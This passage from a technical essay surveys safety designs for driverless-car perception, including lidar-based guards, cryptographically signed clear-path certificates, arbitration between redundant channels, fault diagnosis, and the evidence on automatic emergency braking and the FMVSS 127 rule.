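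The design doesn't require a second lidar. If Apollo and the guard use the same one, both can miss a pedestrian in fog. The guard can lower the car's speed limit as the lidar's range shrinks. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. A 75-metre lidar would then reach 7.5 metres in haze and less than a metre in dense fog, where the car could barely move. The researchers leave measuring the current range to other work, but the right speed limit depends on the accuracy of that measurement.

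### Making the primary system prove that the path is clear

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a guard with its own simple perception can't be good enough. They want a guard to be verifiable, tolerant (it doesn't intervene when there is no danger) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions), and they expect a guard with simple perception to lack one of the three.

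Snow is hard for a simple guard to handle. Flakes near the car reflect laser pulses, and a program that can reliably tell flakes from real obstacles is too complicated to verify, so the guard needs a crude threshold. If it brakes only when at least 10 per cent of the pulses return from close by, it will miss a motorcycle that covers less of the view than that, but a much lower threshold will make it brake for the snow.

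In their solution, the primary system does the difficult work and the guard checks the result. The primary system selects lidar echoes from beyond the car's stopping distance, spread across the path, and submits them to the guard as a certificate with its planned action. Each echo shows that one straight line is clear. If the lines are close enough together, nothing above a certain size can be in the way. The primary system can use any method, including machine learning, to find pulses that passed between the snowflakes, because a bad method only leaves it with too little evidence. It can't forge echoes because the lidar signs each one cryptographically.

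The guard can check the path by dividing its cross-section into squares and looking in each for an echo from beyond the stopping distance. A path 3 metres wide and 2 metres high gives 150 squares, each 20 centimetres across. An upright box at least 40 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres tall would cover at least one whole square wherever it stood, so echoes in all 150 rule it out. A thin post could leave part of every square clear, so ruling one out would require smaller squares. If the primary system has missed a pedestrian, it can still submit a plan to drive on, but it can't find genuine echoes from behind her in the squares she covers.

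Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, develop the idea further. In their version, the primary system sorts the echoes into objects and submits all of them, with each object's velocity and a label for whatever it takes to be ground. The guard makes five checks:

- Neighbouring echoes in an object are close enough together to belong to one thing.
- Their velocities agree.
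- Every cell of the view ahead contains at least one echo.
- Everything labelled as ground is at ground level.
- No object is within the car's stopping distance.

The third check catches an object that the primary system has left out, because the object's cells will be empty. The fourth stops the primary system from labeling a pedestrian as part of the road.

Guajardo and colleagues tested the checks in four situations in the CARLA simulator. The car followed another car, approached a stationary one, encountered a bicycle crossing as in the Tempe crash, and approached two vehicles so close together that the primary system mistook them for one. In the bicycle scene, the primary system had separated the objects correctly, but the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, so the guard would have ordered emergency braking. They report no detection or false alarm rates, so the tests show that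 the checks can work but not how often they fail.

False alarms are the more likely problem. Guajardo and colleagues note that their checks don't yet allow for sensor noise or lost echoes, and that an object at a steep angle to the lidar can fail the first check even though it is in one piece. If a lidar loses one pulse in a thousand and each of 150 squares depends on a single pulse, about 14 per cent of certificates will have a gap. If each square has two pulses and losses are independent, about one certificate in 7,000 will have a gap.

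Empty sky returns no echo, so the certificate records a missing echo as an infinite distance. A black coat that absorbs the pulse also returns no echo, which leaves a gap in the proof. Pulses aimed at the nearby road should always hit something, so a designer could close much of this gap by rejecting infinite distances for those pulses.

The guard uses the same lidar as the primary system, and Jackson and colleagues and Guajardo and colleagues both rely on that sensor being correct. But the guard doesn't rely on the primary system's interpretation of the lidar data.

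### Low, thin, dark and distant objects

The strongest practical objection to all four designs is that simple lidar programs work poorly on objects that are low, thin, dark or shiny. A trained network might still recognise such an object from its colour or surroundings, so a simple guard can miss objects that the primary system detects. That is acceptable if the guard can only add caution, but the guard won't help when the primary system also misses one of these objects.

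Bansal and colleagues would have regulators decide how small an obstacle the car must detect, and derive the speed limit from that. Suppose a lidar program is sure to detect anything taller than 5 centimetres plus 6 millimetres for every metre of distance. It will detect a person lying in the road, about 25 centimetres high, from 33 metres. With half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car can safely drive at up to 62 kilometres per hour. It will detect a 10-centimetre block of wood from only about 8 metres, so a car that must never hit the block could drive at no more than 27 kilometres per hour, which would hold up traffic on most roads.

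The existing evidence also covers only short distances. At speeds above 18 metres per second, a car with the same brakes and delay could not stop within the 36 metres that Buerkle and colleagues tested. That speed is close to the limit calculated for the simulated Perception Simplex car. At 30 metres per second on a motorway, the car would need 90 metres to stop. So far the results support these guards for city driving, and mostly in clear weather.

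Tests on recorded data also tend to undercount the objects that lidar misses, because people usually draw the three-dimensional labels on the lidar data. A dark object that returned no echoes may therefore have no label, and the test won't count it as missed. Labels drawn from camera images, or a test track with known obstacles, would avoid this.

### Why a simple guard still needs evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that credible assurance for the simpler world model is hard to provide, although they share the intuition that a simple program is more trustworthy than a large network. The simpler model may misrepresent the road even if its code is correct.

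Small programs can at least be verified. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Proving it correct took some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Nobody could do that for a modern perception system, but it is feasible for a guard with a few hundred lines of code.

However, the proof has to cover the whole guard. In Perception Simplex, it covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The tested program also grouped echoes into objects and filtered out noise, and Bansal and colleagues leave the proof of those steps to future work. A noise filter could delete a small obstacle after the verified step had found it.

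Even a complete proof would hold only under its conditions, such as that every solid object returns an echo. How often these conditions fail depends on coats, weather and roads, so engineers cannot work it out from the code. But because the proof lists its conditions, engineers can test them on the road, for example by measuring how many pedestrians return too few echoes at 30 metres. There is no similar list of conditions for when a neural network will fail. Engineers would also have to measure how often the proof's conditions fail in scenes that are hard for the primary system.

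### Driving software without an object list

Some newer driving software has no object list for a guard to read. In this design, called end-to-end, one large network takes in sensor data and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Any information it has about a pedestrian exists only as numbers spread through its layers.

Such a network has no explicit world model, so its guard can't make the mistake of sharing one. The guard has to get its obstacle data from another source, and a grid of lidar echoes is an obvious choice. It then only has to check whether the path crosses space that is occupied or not confirmed to be clear.

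But without a list of detected obstacles, the guard can't determine whether the network has registered one. Perception Simplex doesn't intervene when the primary system lists the obstacle, and both monitors from Buerkle and colleagues compare lists with grids. Here the guard has only the path to work from. Suppose a car at 15 metres per second approaches a stopped van. A network that has registered the van might start braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, from 37.5 metres away. The guard needs about 26 metres to stop the car, with hard braking and half a second's delay. If the car is still at full speed at 37 metres, the network may have missed the van or may just be braking a little late. The guard can wait about three quarters of a second for the car to slow before it must brake.

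Developers can also train the network to output a list of objects, which helps with displays and debugging. But the list is a poor basis for a guard because it comes from the same internal layers as the path. When the path fails to account for a pedestrian, the list will often omit her too. The path also doesn't have to depend on the list, so the car can drive at a pedestrian even when the list includes her.

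Certificates can work with end-to-end software because the network doesn't have to supply the evidence itself. A separate program can take the network's path, search the latest lidar scan for echoes from beyond that path, and submit them to the guard. If that program is faulty, it will fail to find enough evidence, and the car will slow down needlessly.

Companies have published much less about their guards than these researchers have. Waymo's onboard validation layer could also check paths planned by end-to-end software, but Waymo hasn't disclosed where the layer gets its obstacle data. The layer is AI-based, so in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms it can reduce risk but can't by itself assure the car's safety.

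NVIDIA runs a complete conventional driving system alongside its end-to-end model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the arrangement in January 2026, when the company announced its Alpamayo driving models. An evaluator lets the end-to-end model drive where it can do so confidently and otherwise hands control to the conventional system, whose decisions engineers can trace. The conventional system has its own world model, which could include a pedestrian the end-to-end model has missed.

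Whether that saves her depends on the evaluator. If it relies on the end-to-end model's confidence, it will leave that model in control, because the model is confident that the road is empty. In the image-recognition experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, confidence did not protect against shared errors. It would be better for the evaluator to check the end-to-end path against the obstacles the conventional system detects, but it would then need a rule for choosing between the two systems when they disagree.

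## Handling disagreement, or building one model from diverse perception

Any car with two world models needs a rule for handling disagreements, because the models will disagree many times on an ordinary trip. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, point out that recognising a perception error requires knowing what is really on the road. In a test car, the human driver supplies that knowledge. A driverless car can only compare its channels, which can reveal a disagreement but not which model is wrong, or whether both are.

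### A thousand false alarms for each real catch

Suppose that once in 10 hours of driving, a phantom (an obstacle that isn't there) appears in the guard's model in the car's path, and that once in 10,000 hours, the guard catches a pedestrian whom the primary system has missed. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, the guards would brake for 1,000 phantoms and one missed pedestrian every day.

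A guard better at detecting pedestrians would hardly change this ratio of phantoms to pedestrians, because the primary system misses so few pedestrians. The designer has to remove phantoms instead, most simply by making the guard wait for confirmation. Many phantoms come from a stray echo or a burst of spray and disappear almost at once. If the guard takes 10 readings a second and a tenth of the phantoms survive from each reading to the next, waiting for three more readings removes all but one in 1,000. The guard would then brake for one phantom and one pedestrian every 10,000 hours.

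The wait lasts 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres. Even without the wait, the car needs about 26 metres to stop, assuming half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian first appears 26 metres ahead, a car that waits will hit her at about 7 metres per second. Waiting also doesn't filter out a phantom that appears in every reading, such as the radar echo of a steel bridge, which persists until the car is underneath.

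### What a needless stop costs

A guard that raises 1,000 false alarms for each missed pedestrian it catches may still be worth having if a needless stop does little harm. Suppose that each of those pedestrians would otherwise have died. If one hard stop in 10,000 causes a death, the needless stops cause 0.1 deaths for each life saved. If one in 500 does, they cause two deaths for each life saved, and the car would be safer without the guard.

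The usual concern about sudden braking, given in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, is that the driver behind doesn't expect it and may run into the car. The paper offers no crash data, but a rough calculation supports the concern. Two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The front car brakes for a phantom at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 14 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. He needs 41 metres to stop but has only 29, so he hits the front car at about 12 metres per second. If the front car had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the gap would never have fallen below about 8 metres.

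Needless braking is common enough to bother drivers. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months, though it knew of no crashes or injuries. A human driver can often cut a false stop short by pressing the accelerator, but an empty taxi has no one to do this.

Designers may also be tempted to weaken the protection because false alarms cause harm. Uber programmed the car that killed Elaine Herzberg to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid unnecessary violent stops.

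### Either, both or a majority

When two channels disagree, the simplest rules are to brake if either reports an obstacle, to brake only if both do, or to add a third channel and follow the majority. To compare these rules, suppose each channel misses 110 important objects in a million encounters, mostly in the same rare, hard scenes, as in the earlier example. Suppose each also reports a one-second phantom obstacle once in 10 hours, independently of the others.

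| Rule | Objects missed in a million encounters | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 110 | 1 in 10 hours |
| Brake if either of two reports an obstacle | 10 | 1 in 5 hours |
| Brake only if both report it | 210 | 1 in 180,000 hours |
| Brake if two of three report it | 28 | 1 in 60,000 hours |

Requiring both channels to agree before the car stops nearly eliminates needless stops, but the car then misses more objects than it would with one channel, because a miss by either channel is enough to prevent a stop. A safety channel under this rule can't catch objects that the primary channel misses. Majority voting is a worse compromise than it looks, because it needs a third perception system and ignores a pedestrian that only one channel detects, which is when the car most needs that channel.

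The last column is also optimistic because phantoms share causes, just as misses do. For example, spray that produces a false obstacle for a lidar may also produce one for a camera.

Some designs compare the two world models directly and stop the car if they differ. Hanselaar and colleagues liken this to the majority voting common in aviation. Three altimeters in an aircraft measure the same height and should give nearly the same number, but two different perception systems will constantly place the edge of a bush or the corner of a parked car slightly differently. Hanselaar and colleagues expect a car that reacts to such differences to stop far too often. Checking the planned path against the guard's model avoids many of these stops, because differences away from the path don't matter.

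### Planning inside both models

A guard that checks only the path can still raise false alarms when nothing is wrong with either channel. Suppose the primary system draws a tight box round a parked van and plans to pass close by. The guard's simpler software draws a larger box, the path clips the corner of that larger box, and the guard blocks a safe plan.

Mehmed and colleagues prevent this by giving the planner the guard's free space before it plans a path. The planner uses only the ground that is free in both the guard's and the primary system's free space, so any path it finds will also pass the guard's check. In their illustration of a four-lane road, only the left-most lane is free in both, and the car moves there.

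The method also protects against missed objects. If the primary system misses a pedestrian and the guard detects her, the ground she occupies is not free in the merged space, so the planner goes round her or slows down early. Hanselaar and colleagues think this is probably safer than relying on a simple guard to brake, because the main planner is better at finding a safe path. However, the car drives more cautiously, and they see a risk that the two perception systems will become intertwined during development.

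Mehmed and colleagues formally proved that the method excludes such false alarms. They modelled an ideal driving system that never fails and a real one with three parts that can fail: the primary system, the guard's perception, and a checker that lets a plan through only if it fits the guard's free space. A program then compared the outputs of the two systems using k-induction. To show that a property always holds, this technique first checks that it holds in every state the system can reach in its first *k* − 1 steps. It then shows that whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next one.

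The proof assumes that the primary system and the guard's perception do not fail at the same time, and that the checker can fail only by blocking a plan. In an early version, Mehmed and colleagues also had to assume that a working guard would approve every plan from a working primary system. They call this hardly achievable, since different sensors, algorithms and clocks make small mismatches likely. Merging the free spaces lets the design ensure this approval. The program could then prove that as long as the primary system works, the car follows the ideal plan unless the guard's perception is faulty. If it is faulty, the car may follow another safe plan, or the checker may block the plan and leave the car to a backup.

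So two working channels can't produce a false alarm, but a faulty guard still can, by detecting an object that isn't there. If this phantom object fills the whole road, the planner has no clear path.

In the proof, "free space" and "plan" are also abstract symbols with no geometry, and Mehmed and colleagues assume that two working channels always leave room for some path. But a car 1.9 metres wide might approach a gap between two parked vans. Each model shows a gap of 2.4 metres, but one sensor is slightly misaligned, so the two gaps are offset sideways by 0.8 metres and overlap by only 1.6 metres. The car could pass according to either model alone, but it is too wide for the overlap. An engineer could keep the proof intact by calling the misaligned sensor a fault, but the car would still be stuck.

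The condition that only one part fails at a time is the weak point for missed objects, because a scene that hides a pedestrian from both channels violates it. The proof by Mehmed and colleagues does not cover dangers that the guard fails to detect, and they suggest diversity as one way to reduce these dangers.

### The Safety Shell

Merging gives the car one planner and, if that fails, a simple fallback such as braking to a halt. Hanselaar and colleagues object that halting is not always safe, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. Their Safety Shell has two or more complete driving systems, each with its own world model and planner, and an arbiter that selects which one drives.

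The arbiter checks every channel's plan against every channel's world model. Suppose one channel misses a pedestrian in the lane and the other misses a car alongside. Either might plan a path into the object it missed, but the check against both models exposes the collision. For each moment in the next few seconds, the arbiter multiplies the estimated probability of a collision by its severity and treats the plan as dangerous if the result passes a threshold.

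The arbiter then calculates how long the car could continue with that plan and still avoid the danger by emergency braking. Hanselaar and colleagues call this the last safe intervention time. If plenty of time remains, the arbiter does nothing, in case the current channel corrects its plan or another channel's phantom disappears. As time runs short, it hands control to another channel with a safe plan. If no channel has one, it starts emergency braking just before the last safe moment.

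The settings from their simulations show how this might work for a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The channel in control has missed a pedestrian standing 60 metres ahead, but the second channel has detected her. If emergency braking reaches 8 metres per second squared, the car can stop in 14 metres, so it has about 3 seconds before it must brake. The arbiter lets the second channel take over when 1.5 seconds are left and the pedestrian is 37 metres away. That channel can stop the car by braking at about 3 metres per second squared, gently enough for the driver behind. If neither channel offers a safe plan, emergency braking begins with 0.4 seconds left, 20 metres from the pedestrian.

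A phantom that disappears before the car is within 37 metres of it has no effect. If the phantom lasts, the Safety Shell passes control to the channel that reported it, which can change lanes instead of stopping. The Safety Shell therefore still acts when any one model contains a danger, but it waits as long as is safe and responds as mildly as possible.

Delaying emergency braking is safe only if the system has a good estimate of how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop, so emergency braking that begins 20 metres from the obstacle is too late.

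Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with four other designs in simulation, at speeds from 8 to 25 metres per second. They inserted ten kinds of failure, including missed pedestrians, misplaced objects, dangerous plans and phantoms, sometimes in two channels at once. They report that the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted automated driving less.

That is a fair comparison of arbitration rules, but it shows little about perception. Apart from the inserted failures, every simulated world model correctly predicted the movements of all detected objects for three seconds. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favors the simpler models in the rival designs. Because they chose which channels would fail, the results don't show how often real channels would miss the same pedestrian. If they all miss the pedestrian, every plan passes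 every check and the arbiter has no basis for rejecting any of them. The design is also the most expensive of those described here, since each extra channel must be able to drive the car.

### Working out which channel is wrong

The Safety Shell doesn't try to find out which model is wrong. A car with three or more sources can sometimes infer this from the pattern of disagreements. If the lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera is probably wrong.

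*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) turns this reasoning into a general method. Its diagnostic graph links each possible failure, such as "the camera missed an object", to the tests that could reveal it. One typical test counts the obstacles two sensors report in the area both cover, and fails if the counts differ. An algorithm then looks for the set of failures that best explains the test results.

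The number of failures the graph is guaranteed to identify depends on how far the engineers trust the tests. Antonante and colleagues applied the graph to Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator, using 18 tests that compared camera, lidar, radar and fused outputs in pairs. If a test always fails when either output is wrong, the graph can identify any combination of up to five failures. If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong, because they share the same mistake, the limit drops to three. If a test may pass when either or both outputs are wrong, there is no guarantee.

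In the simulations, the best all-round method correctly judged whether a possible failure was present 93.3 per cent of the time. This figure is high partly because most possible failures are absent at any given moment, so "no failure" is usually the right answer. The method found only 67 per cent of the failures that were present, and 85 per cent of the failures it reported were real.

A much simpler rule, which attributes the fault to whichever sensor the designer ranked as less reliable, reached 92.4 per cent. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was right about whether something was wrong 89 per cent of the time. The more elaborate method was right only 77 per cent of the time, because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. Identifying the faulty sensor may therefore add little when a car only has to decide whether to slow down.

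One simulated drive shows both the value of the method and its limit. The camera misses a deer crossing the road but the radar detects it, so the test fails and the monitor raises the alarm 7.19 seconds before the car would hit the deer. At 8.43 metres per second, the car needs only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's, but the lidar misses it too. For a few metres the camera and lidar both show an empty road, so every test passes and the alarm stops until the radar detects the deer again.

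In ten repeats at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came on average 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms, but ten runs of one scene are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could have avoided the silent gap by taking into account that a deer is unlikely to vanish.

### Which misses matter

Even a correct report of a missed object may not require action, for example if the object is a car parked two streets away. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARQ, a neural network that checks whether a missed object makes the car's plan unsafe and, if so, selects a safer one.

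The researchers trained SPARQ on recorded traffic from Las Vegas. They typically deleted one road user from a scene and had a planner choose a path without it. They then restored the road user and scored the path by a ranked list of rules, with avoiding collisions first and staying on the road second. SPARQ learned from these examples to predict the score using the incomplete scene, the path, and a report of the missing road user's position and speed. It can score about 256 paths in 24 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use while driving.

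The alternative is a worst-case check, which forbids any path that crosses ground the missed road user could reach. One version of this check caught 99 per cent of the plans in the most dangerous category, but only 30 per cent of its alarms were correct. SPARQ caught 92 per cent, and 72 per cent of its alarms were correct. In one example, SPARQ changed lanes where the worst-case check would have allowed only a complete stop. In another, it drove off the road to pass a missed vehicle, breaking a less important rule to obey the rule against collisions.

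SPARQ let through 8 per cent of the most dangerous plans, which gives a fair idea of the risk of using judgement to reduce false alarms. It is also a learned network, so it has the same assurance problem as the perception it is meant to back up.

SPARQ relies on a separate monitor to report missed objects. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated those reports by deleting or adding road users, so they didn't test the hardest step, which is detecting the missed objects. SPARQ also treats every report as true. It can filter out a disagreement about an object far from the car's path, but if the monitor reports a phantom straight ahead, SPARQ will respond to it as a real danger. The 1,000 false alarms in the opening example were all in the car's path, so SPARQ would remove few of them.

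### The case for a single model

All these methods require a second model worth consulting. Jha and colleagues doubt that a company would build one, because the second system would get less development and testing than the first.

A weaker second system can still help catch missed objects. Suppose it misses one pedestrian in 100, far more than the primary system does. If its misses were independent of the primary system's, it would still catch 99 per cent of the pedestrians the primary system missed. False alarms are a bigger problem for an underfunded second system. If poor development makes it detect a phantom object every hour instead of every 10 hours, it makes 10,000 needless stops for each real catch, and the company has a strong reason to reduce its sensitivity.

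The argument also applies mainly to a second learned system that does the same job as the first. A simple guard that reads only lidar distances needs far less development, as the designs by Bansal and colleagues and by Buerkle and colleagues show.

Jha and colleagues would keep one model, feed it from many different sensors, and focus on making it accurate. Combining sensors is not new, and Uber's car did it badly in Tempe. They say the tracker's model of the world was too poor, and its method of updating that model did not take into account what the model already contained. A model holds the results of many earlier readings, so one new reading should seldom be able to overturn it.

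### Predicting what the sensors will report

Perception systems usually build a model from sensor readings. Jha and colleagues reverse this by having the system use the model to predict what each sensor will report next, then compare the prediction with the actual report. They call this predictive processing, a term from a theory of how the brain perceives. If the error is small, the system makes a small correction to the model. If the error is large, which they call a surprise, the system investigates.

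Jha and colleagues compare the method to the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking. The filter updates an estimate, such as the distance to a van, by

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + R).

Here P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's measurement, so the update depends mostly on whichever is more accurate. Suppose the model predicts that the van is 30 metres away, with a standard error of 0.5 metres, and a camera with a standard error of 2 metres measures 32. K is then about 0.06, and the new estimate is 30.1 metres. A difference of 2 metres is normal for that camera. If a lidar with a standard error of 0.1 metres measures 32, the difference is almost four times the combined standard error of the prediction and the measurement, and the system should look for the cause.

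Predictive processing extends this from distances to the kind of object and its intentions. If the system can't tell whether it has detected a cyclist or a pedestrian, it can keep both possibilities and see which predicts better. A cyclist usually moves with the traffic, while a pedestrian usually moves across it. Someone crossing the road at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second will be 1.5 metres from the cyclist's predicted line after one second.

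The same process can reveal an object that no detector has recognised. For example, if an overturned truck hides a vehicle the car was following, the model predicts that the detector will report the vehicle, but the detector reports nothing.

If a single report omits a vehicle, the omission may be a momentary error, so the system keeps the vehicle in the model for a few frames. If the vehicle stays missing, a second, slower software layer looks for the cause. It can check the map for an exit the vehicle may have taken before it adds an unknown obstacle to the model and slows the car.

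Jha and colleagues list three possible responses to a surprise: adjust the sensors, the model or the world. If fog hides the lane markings from the cameras, the system can infer the lanes from the movements of other cars, which its radar still detects. If the sun dazzles a camera, the car can change its surroundings by moving into the shadow of a lorry. When many sensors report large errors together, the model itself is probably wrong, and the system may have to rebuild it from fresh readings.

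When only one sensor reports a large error, some researchers consider it reasonable to assume a temporary glitch and ignore that sensor for a while. In the simulated drive with the deer, only the radar detected the animal. If the system's model showed an empty road, the other two sensors would match its prediction, and by this rule it could discard the only correct report. A single model therefore still has to arbitrate between sensors, and it does so during the update, where an outside guard can't observe it.

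Relying on predictions can also make a system slower to detect something new. Suppose a sensor returns evidence that is 100 times more likely if a pedestrian is present than if the road is empty. A system that starts with a 10 per cent probability of a pedestrian ends up at 92 per cent, but one whose model leads it to start at 0.1 per cent reaches only 9 per cent and may keep driving.

The slower layer is more cautious when it adds possible objects than when it reclassifies real ones. Jha and colleagues maintain that it can only make the model more cautious, so mistakes in its reasoning can't reduce safety, but their own example counts against this. In it, a camera detects a bicycle on a freeway where there is really a van with a picture of a bicycle on its back. The layer applies the rule that bicycles aren't allowed on freeways and reclassifies the object as a van. If somebody were cycling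 there illegally, the same reasoning would misclassify her as a van, and the car would predict that she'd move at the speed of traffic.

### A system that is blind to red cars

Jha and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, using the example of a system that can't detect red cars. The system predicts no red cars and its sensors report none, so the prediction error stays at zero until the vehicle hits one.

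They call this a systemic fault, meaning one that affects a significant part of the possible inputs for a significant time. Placing everything 10 feet too far to the left, or drawing every box 10 per cent too small, is also a systemic fault. Prediction can't expose such faults, because the same distortion affects both the predictions and the reports.

Their answer is to find systemic faults before the car goes on the road. Engineers simulate a world, render it as sensor data with some rain and fog, and run the perception software on that data. They then compare the resulting model with the simulated world, whose contents they know exactly. They suggest that a few million simulated miles could give reasonable assurance. They argue that this is much less than ordinary test driving would need because the engineers are looking only for broad blind spots, not very rare events.

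This should work for red cars. They are common, so any reasonable simulation will include them, and the missing ones will show up in the comparison within the first few miles.

Many blind spots are narrower. Suppose a system consistently fails to detect trucks lying on their sides. If such a truck turns up once in a million miles, a test of 3 million miles has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If it turns up once in 10 million miles, the chance is 26 per cent. Even at that lower rate, if one in 100 encounters is fatal, the blind spot causes one fatal accident in a billion miles, which is the total allowed for a car ten times safer than a human driver. Engineers can add overturned trucks to the simulation once they have thought of them, but most of the danger comes from objects that nobody has thought of.

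Jha and colleagues divide perception errors into brief ones, which prediction should expose, and systemic ones, which simulation should find. The overturned truck doesn't fit either category well. The detector misses it in every frame, so there may be no surprise. It is also too rare to appear reliably in the simulation. The truck caused a surprise in the earlier example only because another vehicle disappeared behind it.

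The simulated images also have to resemble real ones in the features the network uses. A detector may recognise every red car that a graphics program draws and still miss a real one when low sunlight reflects off its paint.

Different sensors offer more protection here than simulation does, because a lidar measures distance regardless of paint colour. If the model contains an open road and the pulses return from 20 metres, the lidar data contradict the prediction even though the camera data don't. Whether the system detects this contradiction depends on what it compares. Jha and colleagues expect predictions at the level of detected objects to be suitable, but leave the choice to experiment. At that level, a lidar detector trained on labels that also leave out red cars would miss the car, and its output would match the prediction. If the system predicts the raw distances instead, the red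 car produces a large error whether or not any detector recognises it. A drifting plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust also produces a large error, so the designer again has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

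## An emergency backup outside the world model

A world model built from several kinds of sensor can still leave out a pedestrian, and any guard that relies on that model will approve a plan to drive into her. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a last layer, an emergency backup that does not use the primary world model. It has its own route from a sensor to the brakes, and its software is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

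A basic version needs two numbers from a forward radar: the distance *d* to whatever is ahead and the speed *v* at which the gap is closing. It brakes when

d < vL + v²/(2b),

where *L* is the delay before the brakes act and *b* is the braking. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes for a stopped van at 21.6 metres. It doesn't matter whether the primary system has missed the van, because the backup gets the radar echo directly.

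Engineers may be able to argue that such a short program is probably faultless. They could then use the limit on joint failure that doesn't require the two systems to fail independently. But the argument has to cover the radar too. If the radar discards echoes from stationary objects, as many older ones did, the backup won't stop the car from hitting the van, even if its code is faultless.

### What automatic emergency braking achieves

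The nearest existing equivalent is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is standard on almost all new cars in the United States. It works best against front-to-rear crashes. In slides for insurance professionals, Wakeman (2025) gives a 50 per cent reduction in front-to-rear crashes with AEB, and a 27 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes with AEB that includes pedestrian detection. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs a data-sharing partnership with carmakers, reports nearly 60 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes for models from 2021 to 2023.

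The effect on insurance claims is smaller because claims cover many crashes that braking for an obstacle ahead can't prevent. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute found that cars with AEB alone had a 13 per cent lower rate of property damage claims. The study covered only Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026).

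Front crash prevention systems have improved rapidly in track tests. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a tougher, higher-speed test, and only three of the first ten small SUVs did well. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings. Alaniz's *Most Auto-Braking Systems Actually Work Now, Says IIHS* (2025) notes that the systems still have trouble detecting and avoiding motorcycles.

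Crossing traffic is a much larger gap. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which AEB was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but completely ineffective when another car crossed at a junction.

None of these figures measures how well AEB would protect a driverless car. Human drivers often hit the car in front after looking away, and radar easily detects the back of a car in plain view. A driverless car doesn't get distracted, so a larger share of its crashes will involve objects that are hard to perceive. Jha and colleagues suspect for a similar reason that last-second protection may work less well against the unpredictable failures of autonomous systems. On the other hand, carmakers have to avoid annoying an attentive driver with early braking, which matters less when nobody is driving.

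Halving crashes would also fall far short of the safety target. Suppose the primary system heads for a fatal collision once every 10,000 hours, and the target is one fatal accident every 10 million hours. The backup can fail in at most one of every 1,000 such emergencies. If it failed in half of them, there would be a fatal accident every 20,000 hours.

### The American standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, would make AEB compulsory and set a minimum performance. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* lists the main requirements for new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds:

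- They must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead in the same lane at speeds up to 62 miles per hour.
- They must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.
- They must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to 90 miles per hour, and for a pedestrian at up to 45.

With the delay and braking used above, a car travelling at 62 miles per hour needs 62 metres to stop. At that distance, a simple radar can easily confuse a stopped car with a sign beside the lane. False alarms are therefore harder to avoid if the backup must prevent collisions at high speed.

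NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the standard. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report, the group considers the 62-mile-per-hour requirement unrealistic and expects cars built to the present standard to brake erratically.

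On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces the change as an extension. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

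Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The IIHS results give them some support, since carmakers improved quickly once they faced a tougher test. But the two IIHS groups contained different vehicles, and a car that does well in that test may not meet FMVSS 127.

### When the backup also uses learned perception

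FMVSS 127 sets performance requirements for AEB but doesn't specify how it must work. A carmaker has good reason to use a neural network to detect pedestrians in the dark, because people reflect radar weakly and simple rules have trouble telling them from clutter. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some driver-assistance systems already use machine-learned perception.

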